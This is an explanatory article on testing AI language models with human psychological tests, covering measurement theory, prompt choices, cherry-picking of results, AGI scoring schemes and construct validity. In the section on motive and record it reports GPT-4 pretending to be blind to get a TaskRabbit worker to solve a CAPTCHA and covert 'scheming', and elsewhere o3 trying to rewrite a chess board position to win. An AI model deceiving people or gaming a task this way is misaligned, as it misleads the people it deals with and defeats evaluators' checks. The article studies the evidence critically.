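# Judging AI by Human Psychological Tests: Selective Test Choice, Validity and Safeguards

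## Why AI systems are given tests made for people

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have been building tests of human abilities and traits, including intelligence scales, personality questionnaires, memory tasks, and stories that show whether a child can follow what somebody else believes. Researchers and AI companies now give many of these tests to AI systems. They usually test a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Papers and news stories then report the scores as findings about what the model can do or what it is like.

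Those findings can change greatly between versions of a study. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, solved 93% of a set of false-belief tests, matching the performance of nine-year-old children. These tests are short stories in which a character lacks some information, followed by questions about what that character will think or do. Kosinski later revised the tests and repeated the study. In the new version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the same model solved 20%, below the average for three-year-olds.

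Understanding a swing like that requires knowing something about how psychologists build a test and what happens when a program takes one.

### How psychologists build a test

A psychological test is designed to measure a construct, a general trait or ability that cannot be observed directly, such as working memory or extraversion. According to *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024), test makers define a construct by stating what it means and how it relates to other constructs, and by specifying which observable variables will stand in for it.

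Take extraversion. The makers write items, for example "I start conversations with strangers", which people answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They need many such items, because any single one also picks up other things: a shy person who sells insurance may talk to strangers all day. A large sample of the people for whom they intend the test then answers every item, and the makers fit a measurement model, a statement of how the answers depend on the trait. A simple one looks like this:

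$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \theta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a person's answer to item $j$, and $\theta$ is that person's level of extraversion. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item depends on the trait, $\tau_j$ is the expected answer when $\theta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else that affects the answer, such as having a job in insurance. Because $\theta$ can't be observed directly, the test's makers estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. Once all answers are on a common scale, the model implies that two items correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 predict a correlation of 0.42. If the correlation in the sample is far from that, the makers drop an item or rethink the construct.

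Interpreting a score also requires norms, the distribution of scores in a reference group. Suppose adults average 30 points on a ten-item version, with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who scores 39 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and, if scores follow a bell curve, ahead of about 93% of adults. Makers of a serious test also check its reliability (whether scores stay stable over repeated runs) and its construct validity (how well evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the intended construct).

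All of this evidence comes from people. A program can also score 39, which would put it at the 93rd percentile, but whether that percentile means anything depends partly on measurement invariance. A test has this property when test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, regardless of which group they belong to.

### How a language model takes one

The researcher types the test into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model picks the most probable option almost every time.

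In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and does not look inside. The prompt ends mid-sentence, just as Sam is telling a friend on the phone what the bag is full of, and the first word the model adds counts as its answer. Kosinski reset the model after each answer so that it could not draw on what it had already written, a step that is impossible with a child.

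Researchers can measure how firm such an answer is in two ways. In the first version of his study, Kosinski read off the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned, which for one indirect wording of the question were 82% for "chocolate" and 14% for "popcorn". In the revised version, he collected 1,000 completions from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, and all of them gave "chocolate". A researcher who takes the most probable word would mark the 82% answer as a pass, while one who draws a single answer at temperature 1 would get something other than "chocolate" nearly one time in five. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, choices of this sort, such as between a model's internal values and its written replies or between free and multiple-choice answers, can lead to drastically different conclusions about ability. Löhn and colleagues point out that a temperature of zero can make a model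 perfectly consistent from one run to the next while showing only a small fragment of its behaviour.

The type of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a bare question with another question, as though it were continuing an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in answering requests. Kosinski put the words "Complete the following story" before each story for the chat models, but not for models that simply continue text. This adjustment is sensible, but it means the two groups did not take exactly the same test. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) lists further choices of this kind. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt tends to improve reasoning, so a researcher who leaves it out may underrate the model. Models can also favour whichever option comes last, so the options need shuffling.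 Answers that run to several paragraphs have to be graded, and researchers increasingly use another language model to do it.

Many human tests rely on pictures, toys or a screen, and researchers often replace these with text. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the successful AI entries received each grid as an array of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, because models did much better with digits than with images. A person sees a red rectangle where the model gets a block of 2s, so it is debatable whether the two have solved the same puzzle.

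There is a little direct evidence on how such a substitution affects results. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) turned a visual learning game into text for GPT-5, which came to favour the goals and actions that had worked. In an exploratory run, a later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game on its web page, as human participants do, and tended to repeat the same choices whether or not they worked. Because both the model and the format changed, the cause of the difference is unclear.

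### Which tests researchers use, and why

Löhn and colleagues collected 25 studies that appeared between June 2022 and September 2023. Together, the studies used 34 human tests to measure 12 constructs, and 17 of them examined only GPT-3 and its successors.

The false-belief stories come from developmental psychology, which uses them to trace what children understand at what age. A second large group is laboratory tasks for cognitive functions such as memory, learning and self-control. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) converts 25 of these tasks into text for AI agents, each with behavioural data from more than 500 people. Personality questionnaires are also popular. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) describes a study in which GPT models scored high on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism compared with the average of a human sample. Other tests come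 from clinical practice, where specialists use them with patients. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT two tests of reading other people's thoughts and feelings, and compared its results with those of typically developing people and clinical groups. AI systems are also given IQ-style tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and with Raven's Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern.

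The last of these habits is old. In *Large language models aren't people*, Mitchell told MIT Technology Review that people have been giving IQ tests to machines since the beginning of AI. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023) points out that language-based tests are the staple of psychology and that, until recently, only humans could take them. Machines can now handle language, so anyone with access to a chatbot can paste in a questionnaire.

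Researchers give AI systems tests made for people largely because it is convenient. The items already exist, some with decades of research behind them, and readers who don't know any AI benchmarks can understand a result like "the level of a nine-year-old". Human scores are often available too, or researchers can collect them with the same materials. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared two families of models with 1,907 people on one battery of tests. Companies want such comparisons too. At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose rating AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, by the percentage of people each system outperforms. Their reference group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.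 They call for new tasks that developers have never seen, rather than published tests.

There is also a scientific case for treating language models as participants in psychology experiments, an approach called machine psychology. The argument is that nobody can yet infer a large model's behaviour from its internal workings, and outsiders often cannot inspect those workings because the company keeps them secret. Psychologists have always faced a similar problem with people. Kosinski calls the human brain the original black box, and Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, base their argument on the same comparison, since psychology developed as a way to study minds without direct access to brain activity.

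Hagendorff and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks fit these models poorly. Researchers traditionally train a system on one set of examples and test it on another from the same source. That separation is hard to maintain when the training data include much of the internet, and the interesting abilities are ones that no one trained for directly. A benchmark also measures only performance, whereas an experiment can show how the system reaches its answers, which helps to predict where it will fail. In such an experiment, researchers predict that a system will show behaviour Y if it has construct X and behaviour Z if it does not, and they use control conditions to rule out other explanations for Y. The results can be hard to interpret. For example, GPT-3 made some of the same mistakes that people make on classic decision problems, but later models mostly did not. Hagendorff and colleagues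 suggest that the problems may have become too easy for the later models, or may have been in their training data.

Another argument is that human tests are meant to measure abilities that carry over from one task to another. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo notes that computers beat the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to do so at Go, so success at one task was a poor guide even to a similar one. Hernández-Orallo wants AI evaluation to measure such abilities too.

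These arguments support borrowing psychology's experimental method much more than its finished tests and norms, and several of the advocates would agree. Hernández-Orallo holds that human tests cannot be used directly to measure AI. Hagendorff and colleagues warn against reusing published items word for word. They also treat a model's answers to a personality questionnaire as describing the model only under that prompt, because a different prompt can produce a different personality. Mitchell would rather borrow from researchers who study babies and animals, because they cannot assume that their subjects approach a task as an adult human would.

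### Three claims that one score may have to carry

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and it gets 950 right. The modest reading is that, with this prompt and these settings, the model answers about 95% of such problems correctly. Careful counting is nearly enough to establish that.

A bolder reading is that the model has the ability to multiply. If so, it should also succeed with longer numbers and with the same calculations in a story about crates of oranges, but the test result doesn't guarantee this. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 article for Science News, Ananya reports an experiment in which GPT-4 and two predecessors were perfect on one- and two-digit multiplication but got hardly any four- and five-digit problems right. Some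 of their correct answers rested on wrong intermediate steps. Inferring an ability from a task is usually safer with people, because testers know from large samples which performances go together. Hernández-Orallo cautions that skills can go together in humans without being the same thing, and that a machine may have one without the other.

The boldest reading is that the model multiplies the way people do. This adds a claim about computation, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish from a claim about outputs in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Suppose a person sees an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M$ through a computation $f$, while a model sees the same action and infers $M'$ through $f'$. One can ask whether the outputs match ($M = M'$) or whether the computations do ($f = f'$). A lookup table of products would match people's outputs but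 not their computations, although Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use lookup tables too. They also imagine an engineer who has heard of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and reaches for its own head. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes the test without recognising itself, but this is no reason to doubt the test when a child takes it.

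Researchers can test whether an AI system can do a task without claiming that it works like a person. A pocket calculator can multiply, for example, though it does so differently from a schoolchild. Burnell and colleagues deliberately rate what a system accomplishes and leave open how. Researchers disagree about whether a model must use human-like strategies to count as having an ability. A test score alone cannot show that a model is human-like. That claim requires evidence about mechanisms, of the kind in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026).

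Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over whether language models understand other minds comes from confusing these readings. Both sides can be right, because those who say yes mostly point to matching answers, while those who say no mostly argue that the computation behind the answers differs from ours. Kosinski's figures of 93% and 20% are compatible in a similar way, since they describe one model's performance on two different sets of tasks. The phrase "the level of nine-year-old children" is harder to limit to the tasks tested, because readers will think of everything else a nine-year-old can do.

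## Choosing tests to fit a conclusion

Anyone reporting on an AI system has many tests to choose from, and most systems do well on some and badly on others. Cherry-picking means choosing or reporting tests, versions or scores, knowingly or not, because of the conclusion they yield. It can make a system look better or worse than it is. A company might advertise the one memory test on which its model beats people, while a critic publishes the one puzzle the model gets wrong.

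Some selection is legitimate, since nobody can run every test. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient notes has good reason to test reading and writing and to ignore musical ability. It would have picked the same tests if the software had done badly on them, so the choice did not depend on the scores. If the software scores well, the hospital may conclude that it summarises notes well. The same choice of tests would be misleading if the hospital claimed that the software was as intelligent as a doctor.

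### Two practices that resemble cherry-picking

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on material that resembles the test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way. This changes the model itself, while selective reporting changes only which results readers see. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrased or new questions, which can expose a model that has learned the old ones. New questions don't correct for selective reporting, because if a company ran twenty tests and published three, the model may do just as well on new versions of those three.

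In a subtler case, an honest researcher settles the details of an analysis after seeing the data. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish this from deliberately fishing for a result. Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the statistic that the researcher reports, and $\phi$ all the decisions made in the analysis, such as which answers to exclude.

- A researcher who fixes the decisions beforehand reports $T(y;\phi)$.
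- A researcher who fishes tries many sets of decisions and reports the best result, $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$.
- A researcher on forking paths runs a single analysis, $T(y;\phi(y))$, but would have made other, equally reasonable decisions if the data had been different.

In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, a team of psychologists used a questionnaire to relate men's arm circumference to their opinions on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, two questions fitted poorly with the rest of the scale, and the effect the team was looking for became statistically significant only when they dropped those two. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have been sensible, but the data prompted it. Rubin (2017) describes the general pattern. A researcher drops an item because it lowers Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items go together, but might have kept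 it with another sample from the same population.

The same can easily happen with an AI system. Suppose a model refuses to answer a fifth of the items on a personality questionnaire. The researcher could leave those items out, count them as neutral answers, or reword the prompt and start again. Each option is defensible, and a researcher who picks one after reading the answers can truthfully say they ran only one analysis. By the definition above, this is cherry-picking only if the conclusion drove the choice. Either way, the reported result looks more certain than it is, because the usual significance calculation assumes that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data.

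### Where the choices lie

Researchers studying an AI system can choose at least eight things to fit a conclusion: the test, the version of its items, the prompt, the version of the model, the scoring rule, the weight of each part, the human comparison group, and when to stop testing.

A model's score can depend heavily on which version of the test items it receives. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models of the time scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Matrices when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. They scored above most people on the text version and below most people on the picture version, so a writer could support either conclusion while citing the same test.

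Test makers can also keep only the questions that AI systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. This is a reasonable way to build a test on which models can still improve, but those first scores do not estimate how much expert knowledge the models had, because the makers had removed the questions that would have raised them.

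Scoring rules can matter just as much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of whether AI agents cheat at chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a move that was merely bad could count as cheating.

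The same score can rank differently depending on the comparison group. On the extraversion questionnaire described earlier, a score of 39 was higher than those of about 93% of adults. In a group of salespeople with an average of 36 and the same spread, it would be higher than about 69%. Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret either one unless the report names the comparison group.

It is harder for outsiders to see when a researcher chose to stop testing. A researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model passes will nearly always have a pass to report, and one who stops at the first failure will have a failure to report, without either of them misreporting any answers.

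### What selection does to the numbers

A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system takes ten tests and its scores scatter independently around the human average, following a bell curve with a spread of one human standard deviation. Overall, then, the system is average. The expected value of the best of ten such scores is

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 10\, f(z)\, F(z)^{9}\, dz \approx 1.54,$$

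where $f$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $F$ is the share of the curve below $z$. A score 1.54 standard deviations above the average is at about the 94th percentile. By symmetry, the expected worst score is at about the 6th. One reporter can therefore describe an average system as better than 94% of people, and another as worse than 94% of them, with both quoting genuine results.

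Selection distorts less when the test-taker is a person, because human abilities tend to be correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across mental tests. If every pair of tests correlates at $\rho$, a person's scores scatter around that person's general level with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, a single component accounts for 55% of the variation in ten tests, and an average person's expected best score falls from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean to $1.54 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.09$. That is the 86th percentile, so the best of ten tests still overstates an average person's ability.

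An uneven AI profile has the opposite effect. If the system's scores are spread twice as widely as in the first example, its expected best and worst scores are about 3.1 standard deviations above and below the human average. The best score then beats 99.9% of people and the worst beats 0.1%.

Krakauer's data compare AI models with one another, so they don't show that AI systems are less uneven than people. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and fell to 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived, although the last group contained only four models. Even a perfect correlation between tests can hide unevenness. If each new model improved equally at everything, but every model was three human standard deviations better at repeating digits than at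 sorting cards, the two tests would correlate perfectly and every model would still be lopsided by human standards. Krakauer also points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, which pushes up the correlations between tests.

Suppose a system with some ability passes a test 90% of the time, while a system without it passes 20% of the time. If only one attempt was planned and made, a pass is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times as likely with the ability as without it. A reader who was 50% confident that the system had the ability should now be about 82% confident.

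Now suppose the researcher made ten independent attempts and reports only that the system passed. All the reader really learns is that it passed at least once, and

$$\frac{P(\text{at least one pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{at least one pass} \mid \text{no ability})} = \frac{1 - 0.1^{10}}{1 - 0.8^{10}} \approx 1.12.$$

The undecided reader should move to about 53%. A system without the ability would have produced such a report 89% of the time.

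Hiding attempts also weakens the evidence from a failure. A single planned failure counts against the ability by 8 to 1, whereas "at least one failure in ten tries" counts against it by only about 1.5 to 1. The full record would have been far more informative than either report. Nine passes in ten and two passes in ten could both be reported as "the system passed the test", but the first favours the ability by about 95,000 to 1, while the second counts against it by more than 800,000 to 1.

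### Memory above the human norm, control below it

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, provide a real case in which two opposite headlines would both be accurate. They gave six open models a set of tasks that psychologists use to measure working memory, cognitive flexibility and attentional control. They wrote thirty versions of the prompts, varying format and wording, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

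In the operation span task, the test-taker checks sums while remembering a list of digits. The reading span task uses sentences instead of sums and words instead of digits. In the 2-back task, the test-taker judges whether each letter matches the one two steps earlier. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, the test-taker works out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a row, which is harder when the surrounding letters call for the other response.

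| Task | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| Card sorting, instructions adapted from the human version | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |

Someone could report only the first three rows to claim that AI has a better working memory than people, or only the last two to claim that it cannot concentrate or adapt. De Langis and colleagues put both findings in their title, so any cherry-picking would be the fault of whoever repeated only one.

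Even the claim about working memory depends on the task. Earlier researchers used n-back tasks, which include 2-back, and concluded that ChatGPT's working memory was similar to a person's. A digit span test would have produced a much more impressive result. All the models tested could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%, while people can reverse about five.

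The choice of prompt could also have changed the verdict on control. The largest Qwen model sorted 32% of the cards correctly with instructions adapted from the human version, 48% with added advice on strategy, and 52% when headings organised that advice. With the same three prompts, the larger Gemma model scored 31%, 41% and 20%. No single prompt was best for every model, so a researcher who favoured one model could have chosen a prompt that suited it.

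The model version mattered even more on the flanker task. On rows with conflicting letters, a small Llama model scored 47%, while a variant trained to reason step by step scored 91%. Reasoning raised a larger Qwen model's score from 64% to 98.5%, slightly above the human range. It helped much less with card sorting, where the best score with reasoning was 53%. "AI lacks attentional control" was too broad a conclusion even within this study. The models tested are also mostly from 2024 and small by current standards, so the study cannot support that conclusion about the leading models of late 2026.

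Psychologists usually score people on the flanker task by reaction time, because people rarely make mistakes. De Langis and colleagues could not measure a model's reaction time in the same way, so they compared accuracy and the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The substitution is sensible, but it complicates the comparison with humans because the headline number is not the measure psychologists normally use.

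### Ten equal parts of general intelligence

Averaging many tests is one way to avoid relying on a favoured one. Hendrycks and colleagues try to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches a well-educated adult's range and skill in thinking. They take their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test scores correlate. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad domains, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score".

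| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

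Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, so the scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The main strength of the approach is that psychologists built the theory long before anyone argued about these models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 framework for judging claims about AGI, credits it for this. Under the framework, nobody may narrow a fixed list of domains after seeing a system's performance without declaring a revision, so a company can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset. But the choices of how to adapt the tests for AI, how to weight them and who certifies the result came later, and the framework requires that they be disclosed.

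Hendrycks and colleagues do disclose their weights. They weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, and call this one of many reasonable possibilities. The choice matters because GPT-5's scores are uneven. Calculated from their table, it scores 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics taken together, but 27% on the three memory domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Merging those two domains in the table and averaging their scores would raise GPT-5's overall score to 61%.

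The same list contains six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall to 36%. Another generality score based on the same theory, in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), uses five domains and gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight. A system that scored zero on that half and full marks on everything else would get 50%.

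Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the faculties differently, listing social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking) separately. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some social skills within other domains. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware, though they still want evaluators to measure it. Neither list is obviously wrong, but a system with strong social skills and slow responses would do better on DeepMind's.

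Critics have also objected to total scores that let strengths make up for weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Speed would still contribute nine points to its total, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a system could score 90% overall and still suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile of scores alongside the total.

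Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the same domain scores. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalised mean is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, low scores pull the total down more. Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point higher than in the table above. The total falls to 50% at $p = 0.5$, to 16% at $p = 0$ (the geometric mean), and to 0 at $p = -1$ (the harmonic mean). Averaging the total over $p$ from −1 to 1 gives 24%, which Fourati prefers as a summary.

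This shows that the verdict can depend on the scoring rule, but the 24% depends on choices too. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati gets 16% only by replacing the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times larger, still negligible as a score, would multiply the geometric mean of the ten domains by $100^{1/10} \approx 1.58$ and raise the 16% to about 25%. Fourati supports the 24% by citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. Another benchmark could have supported the ordinary average. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of spatial navigation.

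Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". Its 57% score does not establish this, because it adds up points on a chosen scale without measuring how hard the remaining points are to gain. They recognise this elsewhere in the article, where they judge that most of the gaps need only ordinary engineering but that long-term memory needs a breakthrough. The table of ten scores is much more useful for that kind of discussion than the total.

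### Motive and record

Many people have an interest in how a test comes out. High scores help companies that sell AI systems and researchers who want a striking result. High scores on tests of dangerous abilities can also help people who warn about AI. Low scores help critics who have long predicted failure, and companies that want regulators to see their models as harmless.

These interests are a weak basis for judging a result, because motives are hard to prove and a person with an obvious interest may still be right. For example, the consultancy Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived on Nvidia hardware without defining AGI, which sounded to Forrester more like marketing than measurement. Outsiders can check whether Huang gave a definition, but not whether he believed the claim.

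Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that a focus on misconduct makes pointing out an honest scientist's error seem like an accusation of bad intent. He also worries that it lets other scientists assume their work must be fine because they are not cheating. Critics can avoid both problems by asking instead how many tests, prompts and models the researchers tried, which results they left out, and when they settled on the scoring rule. Preregistration and full reporting make these questions easier to answer.

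Research on ape language shows how much a conclusion can depend on which observations researchers report. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Washoe. As Summerfield and colleagues recount, Washoe learned 132 signs in the first few years and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs. The researchers had strong reasons to hope for success. The Gardners raised Washoe much like a child, Patterson called herself Koko's mother, and proof that an animal could learn language would have made any of them famous. Patterson's collaborators accused her of cherry-picking anecdotes for the media.

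The anecdotes may well have been accurate, but "water bird" is one success out of an unknown number of sign combinations, like one pass in ten tries when the other nine go unreported. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, initially an enthusiast, documented and counted every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published the results.

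Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same weakness in the evidence available by mid-2025 on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a well-known example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much other help the model had.

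They also note that many researchers in this area are sincerely worried about AI and belong to a close-knit community, which makes motivated reasoning a risk. Whether or not that risk can be shown to have affected the research, they want researchers to report how often the behaviour in each striking example occurred and under what conditions. A single case can show that a behaviour is possible if its circumstances are public, but estimating its frequency requires the full set of attempts. They do not conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

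### Rejecting a test after a machine passes it

Selection can also happen after the result is known. A critic says no machine will pass a certain test, a machine passes it, and the critic decides the test was never any good. People who are impressed by AI call this moving the goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI systems master tasks once thought to require human intellect.

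That complaint is sometimes fair, and the constructed test described earlier shows when. If an undecided person trusts that test, their confidence should rise to 82% after a pass and fall to 11% after a failure. Someone who would have taken a failure as strong evidence against the machine therefore has to take a pass as evidence for it. If the test turns out to be worthless, the machine's earlier failures on it were worthless too, so a critic who rejects the pass but keeps the failures is choosing evidence to fit a conclusion.

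New information about what a pass means justifies a revision. Suppose machines without the ability turn out to pass 80% of the time instead of 20%, perhaps because the answers are widely available online. A pass then favours the ability by only $0.9/0.8 \approx 1.13$ to 1, while a failure still counts against it by 2 to 1. The critic can now give a failure more weight than a pass without being inconsistent.

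Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, gives four reasons why a high score might be misleading. The questions may have been in the training data, the model may rely on patterns from very similar questions, it may use accidental clues in the items, or the score may not predict real-world performance as it does for people. These are good reasons to investigate, but a critic who cites one still has to show that it applies to this model and this test, which can be difficult when the company keeps its training data secret. The fair response then is to write altered items that the suspected shortcut would not solve, say in advance what result would count as a pass, and accept the result if the model passes.

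Some objections can't be tested this way. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-5 lacks something most people have, and admits that nobody can yet define it. The intuition could be correct. But until somebody says what the missing thing would let a system do, no result can count against the intuition, so it is not a reason to discount a pass on a particular test.

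Fixing the criteria in advance helps only as far as they are precise. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and say that solving their examples does not prove that a system has solved the task. Evaluators can then use the best tests available at the time, which protects against companies that train their systems to pass a known set of questions. But this also lets graders disagree about whether a system has reached 100%, or ask for a harder test after seeing the score.

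Forrester accuses Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype and another co-author of the definition, of moving the goalposts by turning to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester considers several of these closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The charge would hold if Marcus had adopted the harder requirements because a system had met the earlier definition, but GPT-5, at 57%, had not met it. Forrester says that it wrote down its own criteria in August 2025, before declaring that AGI had arrived in a "barely competent" form. That protects it from the charge of changing the criteria afterwards, although a company can also choose easy criteria in advance.

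## Does the test measure what its name says?

A researcher can report every test, prompt and score and still be wrong about what the scores mean. In the 1950s, psychologists measured empathy by having a judge observe a stranger briefly and then predict the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A judge who assumes that everyone gives the average answer can do quite well without noticing anything about the stranger. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) cites a mathematical analysis which found that such scores depend partly on how the judge sees people in general, so they are poor evidence that the judge can read a particular person.

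### A network of predictions

Some tests don't need a theory of what they measure. An employer who picks workers with a block-sorting test only needs to know that high scorers do the job well. A psychologist who claims to measure anxiety has a harder task, because no single outcome defines anxiety.

In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety disorders have the highest average scores and psychopaths the lowest. Correlations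 with social class, career goals and values are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Predictions from this network that come true are evidence for construct validity. When a prediction fails, the researcher can give up the test or revise the theory. But Cronbach and Meehl warn that "rationalization is not construct validation", and a researcher whose test keeps failing its predictions has to drop the claim that it measures the construct.

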